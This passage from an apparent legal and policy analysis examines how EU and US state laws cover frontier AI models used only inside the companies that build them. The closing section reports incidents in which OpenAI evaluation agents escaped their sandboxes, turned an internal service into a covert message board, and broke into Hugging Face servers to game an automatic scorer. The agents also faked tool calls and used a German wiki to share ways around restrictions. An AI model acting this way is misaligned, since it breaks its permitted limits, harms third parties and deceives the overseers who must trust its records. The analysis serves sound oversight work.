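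Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. An agent that also drafts contracts for the legal department would fail this test, but a company could pass it by restricting the agent to its research teams. In that case, a developer would argue that the exclusion applies first, so there is no general-purpose model that could count as placed on the market under Recital 97. A regulator would argue that the model was legally placed on the market, and the exclusion ended, on the day the company put the agent into service. The text allows either reading, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

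### The exception for internal processes

Under Recital 97, the Act's duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, turn this exception into an example of market placement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a provider also places a model on the market by using it in an internal process that is "essential for providing a product or service" to outsiders or that affects people's rights in the Union. Bird & Bird gives almost the same wording. Pistillo cites the example to support the more ambitious reading of market placement but ends the quotation at "internal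 processes", which makes the example look broader than it is. The full example brings internal models that meet either condition under the Act and implies that others stay out.

These conditions are easy to apply in some cases. If xAI uses Grok to rank every post on a social network, as Musk announced, the ranking is part of the service and plausibly affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that books a company's meeting rooms meets neither condition.

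A coding agent that helps to build the next model is harder to classify. The next model will be a product, so the process that makes it is arguably essential. The developer can reply that its engineers would have built the same product without the agent, only later. That reply gets weaker as agents do more of the work. A company could therefore come to depend on an agent that was only convenient at first, and the FAQ doesn't indicate when that change would count.

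The exception for internal processes may not apply to the most capable models. The next sentence of Recital 97 provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) to train a model. The natural reading of the recital is that the exception covers only general-purpose models without systemic risk, since the sentence on systemic risk would otherwise add little. But a developer could still argue that a model outside the definition in Article 3(63) cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

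Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered in-house systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it could apply to a developer's narrow internal tools and exclude its most powerful ones. Recital 110 also mentions the risk of models training other models. This is a fair argument about what a sensible law would do, but it is less convincing as a reading of the Act, because the Act regulates products and several of its model duties exist to inform other companies that build on a model.

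### Which research the Act exempts

A developer might also rely on one of two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo points out that this exemption concerns work done *on* the system, so the exemption ends when internal use begins. Recital 25 confirms that a system put into service as a result of such research must comply with the Act.

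It is less clear when internal use begins. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers all of pre-training and post-training or only part of them. Anthropic gave staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, so some engineers were relying on a model that others were still developing. A company could call all of this testing, but Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and having an agent edit the company's working code is very different from a laboratory exercise.

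Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption concerns work done *with* the system, so it appears to cover an agent that does AI research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Under the same recital, a system used for research but not developed solely for that purpose remains subject to the Act.

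Pistillo borrows the boundary between scientific and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which draws a similar line and exempts scientific research from some of its requirements. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research carried out under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product-oriented research as scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further. The European Chemicals Agency gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or at full scale. The agency's guidance describes controlled conditions as measures that minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment to the substance.

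Pistillo takes two tests from REACH, one for the scale of the research and one for its purpose. Model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave (for example, by planting a hidden trigger) so they can study the behaviour safely, would pass both. Research into the internal workings of a small model would usually pass too. Work on using graphics chips more efficiently, or on a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems, would count as product-oriented.

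The comparison is useful but rough, because regulators can weigh a tonne of solvent, while the AI Act sets no equivalent limit for research with a model. Pistillo notes that science can also be very large, citing the Large Hadron Collider. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission may decide to count AI research on that scale as scientific. The purpose of research is no easier to judge than its scale. A system might discover a new way for networks to learn through pure science, and its developer might then build the next generation of products on it.

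A developer would probably prefer a comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation. One of its recitals defines scientific research broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Most work at a frontier company would qualify as scientific research under that definition.

Even then, a general coding agent would usually fail, because the developer must have built it specifically for scientific research and use it for nothing else. The definition of science matters more in a case that Pistillo raises in a footnote, where a developer takes a general-purpose model and builds a separate system around it that does only research. Article 2(6) exempts systems *or* models, so perhaps the system can qualify even though the model cannot. The developer would then have put no covered system into service, and Recital 97 would not apply. If the Commission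 also adopted the broad definition of science, this supposedly narrow exemption could cover much of the internal use that worries people.

### A coding agent in Paris and San Francisco

Suppose an American company trains a coding agent using more than 10^25 operations and has no plans to release it. Forty engineers in its Paris office use the agent to rewrite training code and launch experiments for the agent's successor, which the company intends to sell worldwide. After ten weeks the company withdraws the agent from Paris, and only staff in San Francisco continue to use it.

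| Provision | Paris office uses the agent | Only San Francisco uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Own use in the Union (Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(11)) | Covers the system | Does not apply to the new use |
| Deployer in the Union (Article 2(1)(b)) | Covers the company's use in Paris | Does not apply |
| Output used in the Union (Article 2(1)(c)) | Not needed | Applies if someone in the Union uses the agent's work |
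| Model placed on the market through a system (Recital 97) | Arguable | Arguable only because of the earlier use in Paris |

During the first ten weeks, the company is very likely both the provider and the deployer of a covered system. Article 2(6) does not exempt it because the agent's research is product-oriented. Article 2(8) no longer exempts it because the engineers rely on the agent for real work. Whether the duties for general-purpose AI models also apply depends on the unsettled points about Recital 97 and the definition in Article 3(63).

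After the move, the main way the Act could still reach the system is through use of its output in the Union. If the agent writes code that runs in the company's European service, someone in the Union is arguably using its output. If it only writes training code that stays in California, the link to the Union is the successor model, which Europeans will eventually buy. Calling an entire model the "output" of an agent that helped to build it would be a stretch, because the same reading would extend the Act to almost any AI tool used abroad to make a product for export to Europe.

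Even if a regulator won the argument about output, it would gain little, because Article 2(1)(c) mentions systems, not models. To reach the model, the regulator would have to rely on Recital 97, which applies only if a system is on the market or in service. The Act counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service only if that use happens in the Union. An agent used only inside a company in San Francisco would therefore probably fall outside all the model duties.

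The agent in the example started in Paris, which may matter because the Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available of a model, a one-time event. If the model legally reached the market in the first week, withdrawing it from forty engineers might not reverse that, in which case the duties would still apply to the model in California. The company's lawyers would then keep the next agent out of Europe from the start. That would make the Paris office less productive but would hardly change the risk to Europeans, since a flaw that the agent introduces into its successor would reach them wherever the engineers work.

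### The duties that would follow

The easiest argument that the Act covers the company is that it uses the model itself in the Union, and this brings the lightest duties. Research and coding are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so as the provider and deployer of an ordinary system, the company would mainly have to support its staff's understanding of AI and avoid prohibited practices.

According to the European Commission, the provider of any general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the Union must also appoint a representative there. Several of these duties make little sense for a model without customers. Clifford Chance explains that the summary has to appear on the provider's website by the time the model is placed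 on the market. If a secret internal model counted as placed on the market, its developer would therefore have to publicly disclose that it exists.

Article 55 sets the duties that matter most here, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development or use. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. These duties apply even if the provider has no customers, and they are roughly the precautions an outsider would want for a coding agent that can launch training runs.

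A provider also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. This can happen halfway through training, long before release. However, Clifford Chance's account of the guidelines refers to companies that train such models "for placing on the market", so a company that intends to keep its model in-house can argue that it has nothing to notify. The AI Office might then never learn about in-house models, although it would hear early about models that outsiders will soon be able to test themselves.

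The Commission's way of counting models narrows the Act's gap for models kept inside a company. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the same provider belongs to the same model, before or after release. An earlier working document would have treated a retrained version as a new model if the extra training used more than a third of the original computing power, but the final guidelines drop this rule for original providers. So if a company removes the refusals from a model already on sale in the Union and gives that version to its researchers, it is legally still using the released model and cannot claim that the internal version has never been on the market.

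The doubtful cases are therefore models from a new pre-training run that the company has not released. Most are probably released before long. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If a company later releases a model in the Union, the duty to manage systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including the months of internal use. There is no later date at which the law clearly applies to a model that the company never releases, including one it uses only to build a successor.

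### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out specific steps for meeting Article 55. Clifford Chance notes that the drafters of its safety chapter expected only about five to fifteen companies to have these duties. Providers that do not sign the code may show compliance in other ways, but they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

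Much of the safety chapter applies before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework has to name trigger points at which the company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. The company can base these points on elapsed time, training compute, development milestones, the number of people with access, or the tools and permissions available to the model. Giving a coding agent permission to start training runs would be an obvious trigger. The company has to investigate further if the results are worrying, and it must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market.

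Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with development or use only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Pistillo notes that the Code's glossary defines use of a model to include use "by the Signatory or other actors", so a company's own use counts. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory with a covered model therefore cannot wait until release to assess whether its coding agent is dangerous. But signatories set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and Kwon and Casper worry that companies may treat internal environments as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

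The AI Office learns much less than the company does at this stage. It receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, but the framework describes procedures and doesn't show what any particular model can do. That information is in the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company has to submit before placing the model on the market. The report contains evaluation results, the reasons for accepting the remaining risks and a description of how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models.

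EU product rules, including the Act, generally require a manufacturer to prove that a product is safe before it enters the market. The Code, which helps providers comply with the Act, sets its deadline at the same point. This is also practical, because a developer may produce dozens of snapshots during training, and a full report on each would leave the AI Office with many documents about models that no longer exist. However, the deadline never arrives for a model that isn't put on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models used only internally, European regulators will mainly see the company's general framework and its reports of serious incidents, whose deadlines apply throughout a model's life.

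This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kwon and Casper's acceptance that most internal models in productive use count as placed on the market under Recital 97. If they do, the Model Report is due before the company puts the system into service, and the AI Office should receive it while the model is still internal. The pessimistic conclusion makes sense only as a prediction that companies will read "placing on the market" in its everyday sense and wait for the public release. Companies have good reason to do so until the Commission or a court tells them otherwise, and the AI Office would struggle to object to a missing report if it did not know the model existed.

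When a company releases a model, the report has to cover some of what happened before the release and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. In the example, the AI Office might first read about the San Francisco agent in the successor's report, as one of the tools the company intends to keep using. By then the agent would already have helped to build the successor.

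## What American laws ask about internal use

The coding agent in San Francisco probably falls outside the EU AI Act's model duties. But if the company used more than 10^26 operations to train it, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, California law would cover the company before the agent did any work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, whether or not the model has reached a market. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter version in 2024. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording into the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively.

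Most duties in all three laws fall on *large* frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws also cover a much narrower range of harm than the EU AI Act, because they concern only catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

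A model could do most of these things without leaving the company, so the definition covers risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. These laws don't cover an employer's unfair hiring tool, even if it rejects a large number of applicants.

### Public reports follow release

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Before or when it deploys a model, the developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company's own staff are not a third party, so it can use a model internally for six months, for example, without publishing anything about it.

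Giving the model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment either. This exception is sensible, because otherwise a company that asked an outside laboratory to test an early model would have to announce the model publicly. But the exception covers only work on the model itself, so a developer that lends its agent to a contractor to help build a successor has arguably deployed the agent.

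### The clauses on internal use

Other clauses apply before release. A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages such risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also cover how the company secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

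These clauses are binding mainly because the law requires a company to follow its own framework. If the San Francisco company promises in its framework to run a safety test before any agent may launch training runs, it breaks the law by skipping the test, even if nothing goes wrong. But SB 53 requires the company only to describe how it approaches each subject, and sets no minimum standard for most of them. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk by making specific promises than a careless company does by keeping its promises vague.

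A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a company has to report only when it has carried out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. SB 53 partly limits this problem because the company's framework must cover the assessment of internal risks and the company must follow it. But a framework that provided for one assessment a year would produce only one new summary a year. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

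All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests. New York expressly lets its regulator share them with other government bodies, but the corresponding clauses in California and Illinois mention only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which states often lack the resources and expertise to handle. If the San Francisco company told California that its agent had become much better at cyberattacks, the state would have no clear statutory authority to send that summary to the federal government.

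### How the three laws differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text of New York's law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains SB 315 as enacted. The table compares both laws with California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same thresholds as California |
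| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
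| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Only California's law is in force so far. Illinois will phase its law in, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) points out. Companies must send summaries of their internal assessments as soon as the law takes effect, but they don't need a framework that provides for such assessments until a year later. In 2027 Illinois will therefore depend on assessments that companies carry out voluntarily or because of another state's law.

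Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". The second description is more accurate for internal use, because the clauses are nearly identical and a company could send much the same summary to each state.

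The differences matter more for enforcement. The Illinois auditor will have to check compliance with the whole section that contains the framework and the internal-use summaries, and will have access to unredacted documents. New York's new office can make rules, and the statute lets it consider additional reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). This gives New York a different advantage, because the office could clarify some of the law's vague terms without waiting for the legislature.

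### When internal use becomes extensive

One of those vague terms is "extensively". Kwon and Casper examined SB 53 and the RAISE Act before Illinois passed its law, and identified unclear scope as one of three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment. Neither statute specifies whether extensive use depends on how long staff have used a model, how often they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how much they rely on its work. Illinois repeated the term without defining it.

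OpenAI's use of several agent-workdays for each human workday is extensive by any ordinary meaning of the word. It is less clear when use becomes extensive in the early stages, because it can spread gradually, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. A company could hold its review on the first day, when ten people had access, or months later, when whole teams depended on the model, and in either case claim that the review came before it decided to use the model extensively.

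This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe extensive use as the threshold for regulatory obligations. Extensive use is the threshold only for the review. The clause on assessing and managing catastrophic risk and the duty to send summaries both apply to internal use of any extent, so a company that insisted its use was still limited would escape only the review.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does, such as whether the organisation relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would then depend on the company to report these facts accurately. Regulators could instead set a limit on the total computing power used to run the model. That would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless model that summarises documents all day and miss a dangerous one that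 runs for an hour.

### A system that changes every day

Both statutes also rely on assessments at fixed points, but internal systems can change continuously. Because no customers expect stable versions, engineers can retrain a model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools, or split it into variants that develop separately.

Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily through February. To use invented numbers, suppose the company running the San Francisco agent sends California a summary in early January, and the next is due in early April. Under the company's framework, an update is substantial only if it improves the agent's results on a set of research tasks by at least 5 percent. Each day, engineers make a change that improves the results by 1 percent. After sixty days, the agent performs about 82 percent better than the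 version the company assessed (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82), but no single update has come close to the threshold.

In their account, the cumulative change does not trigger disclosure because the company itself defines what counts as a substantial change. The wording of SB 53 makes the problem worse. The framework's criteria for substantial modifications determine when the company must publish a new transparency report, but this duty applies only when it deploys the model. Even an update that improved the agent by 50 percent overnight would not require a report while the agent stayed in-house. The April summary may not help much either. It has to cover "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed the agent again may have nothing new to summarise.

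The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better, at least for the models it covers. Kwon and Casper explain that a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its safety justification. The Code's example of such a change is access to additional tools. But the signatory still decides what is material, which means many small changes can avoid triggering an update under the Code too.

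A simple fix would be to compare each version with the last one the company assessed instead of with the previous day's. The 5 percent threshold in the example would then require a new assessment after five days, and a 50 percent threshold would require one after 41 days, still well before April. None of the three laws requires this comparison, but a company that wrote it into its framework would have to follow it.

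### Asking about models that nobody outside has heard of

A regulator has to know that an internal model exists before asking about it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need facts about a model's training, abilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but often can't demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill targets the risks that make internal use worrying, including scheming and loss of control. It would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI, which none of the three state laws allows a regulator to do. It would also forbid developers to deploy a system without complying.

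However, the bill defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A ban on release is therefore no threat to a company that keeps its model to itself, though for a company that plans to sell its next model it is a serious threat, probably much greater than a $1 million penalty. A company that kept its model in-house would probably still have to hand over its code on request, if in-house research counts as use "in interstate or foreign commerce". But as Kwon and Casper point out, it could ignore this duty for years unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model. The state laws have weaker powers than the federal bill, but those powers apply to internal models, which the bill's main sanction does not cover.

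The circular problem is less serious for well-known companies, because California already knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. It is more serious for companies outside the AI industry. If a trading firm with $500 million in revenue trained a very large model purely for its own trades, SB 53 would cover the firm, but the law has no registration requirement, so the state might never learn of the model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which could lead to a change.

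New York and Illinois will make large developers file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the trading firm's revenue. These statements will therefore mostly identify companies that want to comply, and officials will still have to learn about individual models from the summaries.

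Kwon and Casper also note that the states receive neither the evaluation data nor the methods used to produce the summaries, and have no independent way to verify the company's description. The Illinois audit, which came after their paper, partly answers this criticism because the auditor can check whether the company followed its framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

### The first year of SB 53

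*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in November 2026, ten months after the law took effect. It finds that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

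It still places California at the beginning of implementation. It discusses choices such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. It concludes that California has to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is almost by definition a problem of internal use, since a company automates its own research before it sells the result.

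For internal use, SB 53 has so far relied more on trust than on verification. It does not require an audit, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to inspect a company or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Even if California built up much more expertise, it could still have only summaries to review. One of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the regulator and a company it regulates each employ someone who has thought hard about this problem.

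### The burden on ordinary research

Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a model in daily use at an AI company is often also an experiment, and that a rule covering every such model could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A researcher who changes a system prompt six times in an afternoon cannot write a risk assessment for each change. Companies also reasonably fear that detailed reports about unreleased models will leak to competitors. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, industry groups including TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though some may not have had time to respond to the final changes.

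The objection is weak against the internal-use duties that exist now. California's legislators found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so the main additional work is a quarterly summary. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that required an assessment after every change. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports partly to keep costs down, and cite METR's argument that such reports also remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. But periodic reports fail when a system changes daily. A reasonable compromise would be to require a new assessment when the total change since the last one reaches a threshold, because most experiments would never reach it.

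Some California legislators now want to go much further. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes two bills introduced on 7 December 2026. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development and make them wait before using a new model for that work. SB 53 requires a company to set and follow its own rules for internal use, whereas SB 27 would have the state set some of those rules. Mowshowitz supports both bills and accepts that SB 27 could seriously slow progress in AI capabilities, which is its purpose. The objection about research applies fully to SB 27, so its supporters have to argue that the delay is justified.

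### Federal law and pre-emption

Federal law could override the state laws, but it does not appear to have done so yet. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. DLA Piper (2026) describes a newer bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. The White House has shown less interest in new duties. In October KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported on the White House's hands-off approach and San Francisco AI founders' enthusiasm for it. In November Ziosi and colleagues still presented California's law as evidence for a future federal policy.

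SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted state rules on frontier developers but defined deployment as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does, it could remove the states' internal-use duties and put little in their place.

The state laws also let companies follow a federal standard in place of state rules. In California and New York, an approved federal standard can replace only the rules on reporting incidents. In Illinois, it can replace the whole Act, including the summaries of internal risk. To qualify in Illinois, the federal standard must require outside audits and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The Act does not expressly require the standard to mention internal use.

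SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body, and this exception needs no action by Congress. If an agency hired the San Francisco company to build a model for secret work, and the contract prohibited any disclosure about the model, the company could argue that it did not have to give California a summary of the risks.

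## How the incidents of 2026 came to light

All of these laws depend on what a company notices about its own models. Several incidents in 2026 tested how well companies do this. In the most serious one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were probably responsible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff worked with. The others used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. OpenAI had built both models and was running the test for its own purposes.

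The first signs came during training. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, on 12 May an agent left a note on a shared internal software service, asking for a file it needed for its task. OpenAI had provided the service for fetching software and had not expected agents to communicate through it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

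A month later, on 27 June, the security staff also received a warning when a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and the next day responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the following day.

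Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know which model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data was safe.

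On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, in an attack separate from the one on Hugging Face. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The connection became clear when the two companies compared their evidence.

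OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began. Its executives first spoke about the incident in early August, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). The full technical report followed three weeks later.

### How early OpenAI knew

Press accounts of the technical report give different impressions of how early OpenAI knew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May" that models in testing were getting onto the open internet. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the start of this behaviour, not its discovery, to more than two months before the breach.

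According to OpenAI's report, only some employees knew about the problems in late May, when one internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. On-call responders knew about the board by 27 June. The company says that on 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over an internal service, the leaders who could have ordered a proper response still did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. These leaders were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

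No one has independently confirmed that account. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the incident at OpenAI's invitation, but the period they agreed to examine began on 26 June and excluded both the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation. The late-May date is embarrassing for OpenAI, so there is little reason to think the company invented it, but someone may have noticed something earlier.

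People at OpenAI knew of these warnings for more than six weeks before the break-in, but the information did not reach the right people, even though combining the roles of developer, deployer and user was supposed to help with that. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Weaker monitoring of research was another reason. OpenAI had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated them on internal coding rather than on training and evaluations. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a review tool it recommends to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. These results are likely to be flattering, because OpenAI was testing its tools on an incident it already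 understood. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the evaluation continued after the alert on 27 June.

### What the outside investigators found

Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model.

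Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents sought from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

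In July, drawing on Hugging Face's post-mortem, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. The investigators later corrected this interpretation using the agents' written reasoning, which showed that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, partly to help their peers. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its servers, but only OpenAI had a record of their reasoning, so no outsider could have corrected the mistake without OpenAI's cooperation.

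Even OpenAI's records were not entirely reliable. The investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had faked tool calls (requests to run a command) in at least 96 of them. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. But OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if they concern different logs, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because, as with an in-house hiring tool, there is no second full set of records to check against.

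OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They could not query the research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. However, OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July, but none of why OpenAI took so long to notice.

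### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, in the spring. According to tbreak, agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. They used DseWiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents made backups elsewhere on the site.

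Outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, as Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested OpenAI, and server logs pointed to cloud infrastructure that the company sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own and called for more openness about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

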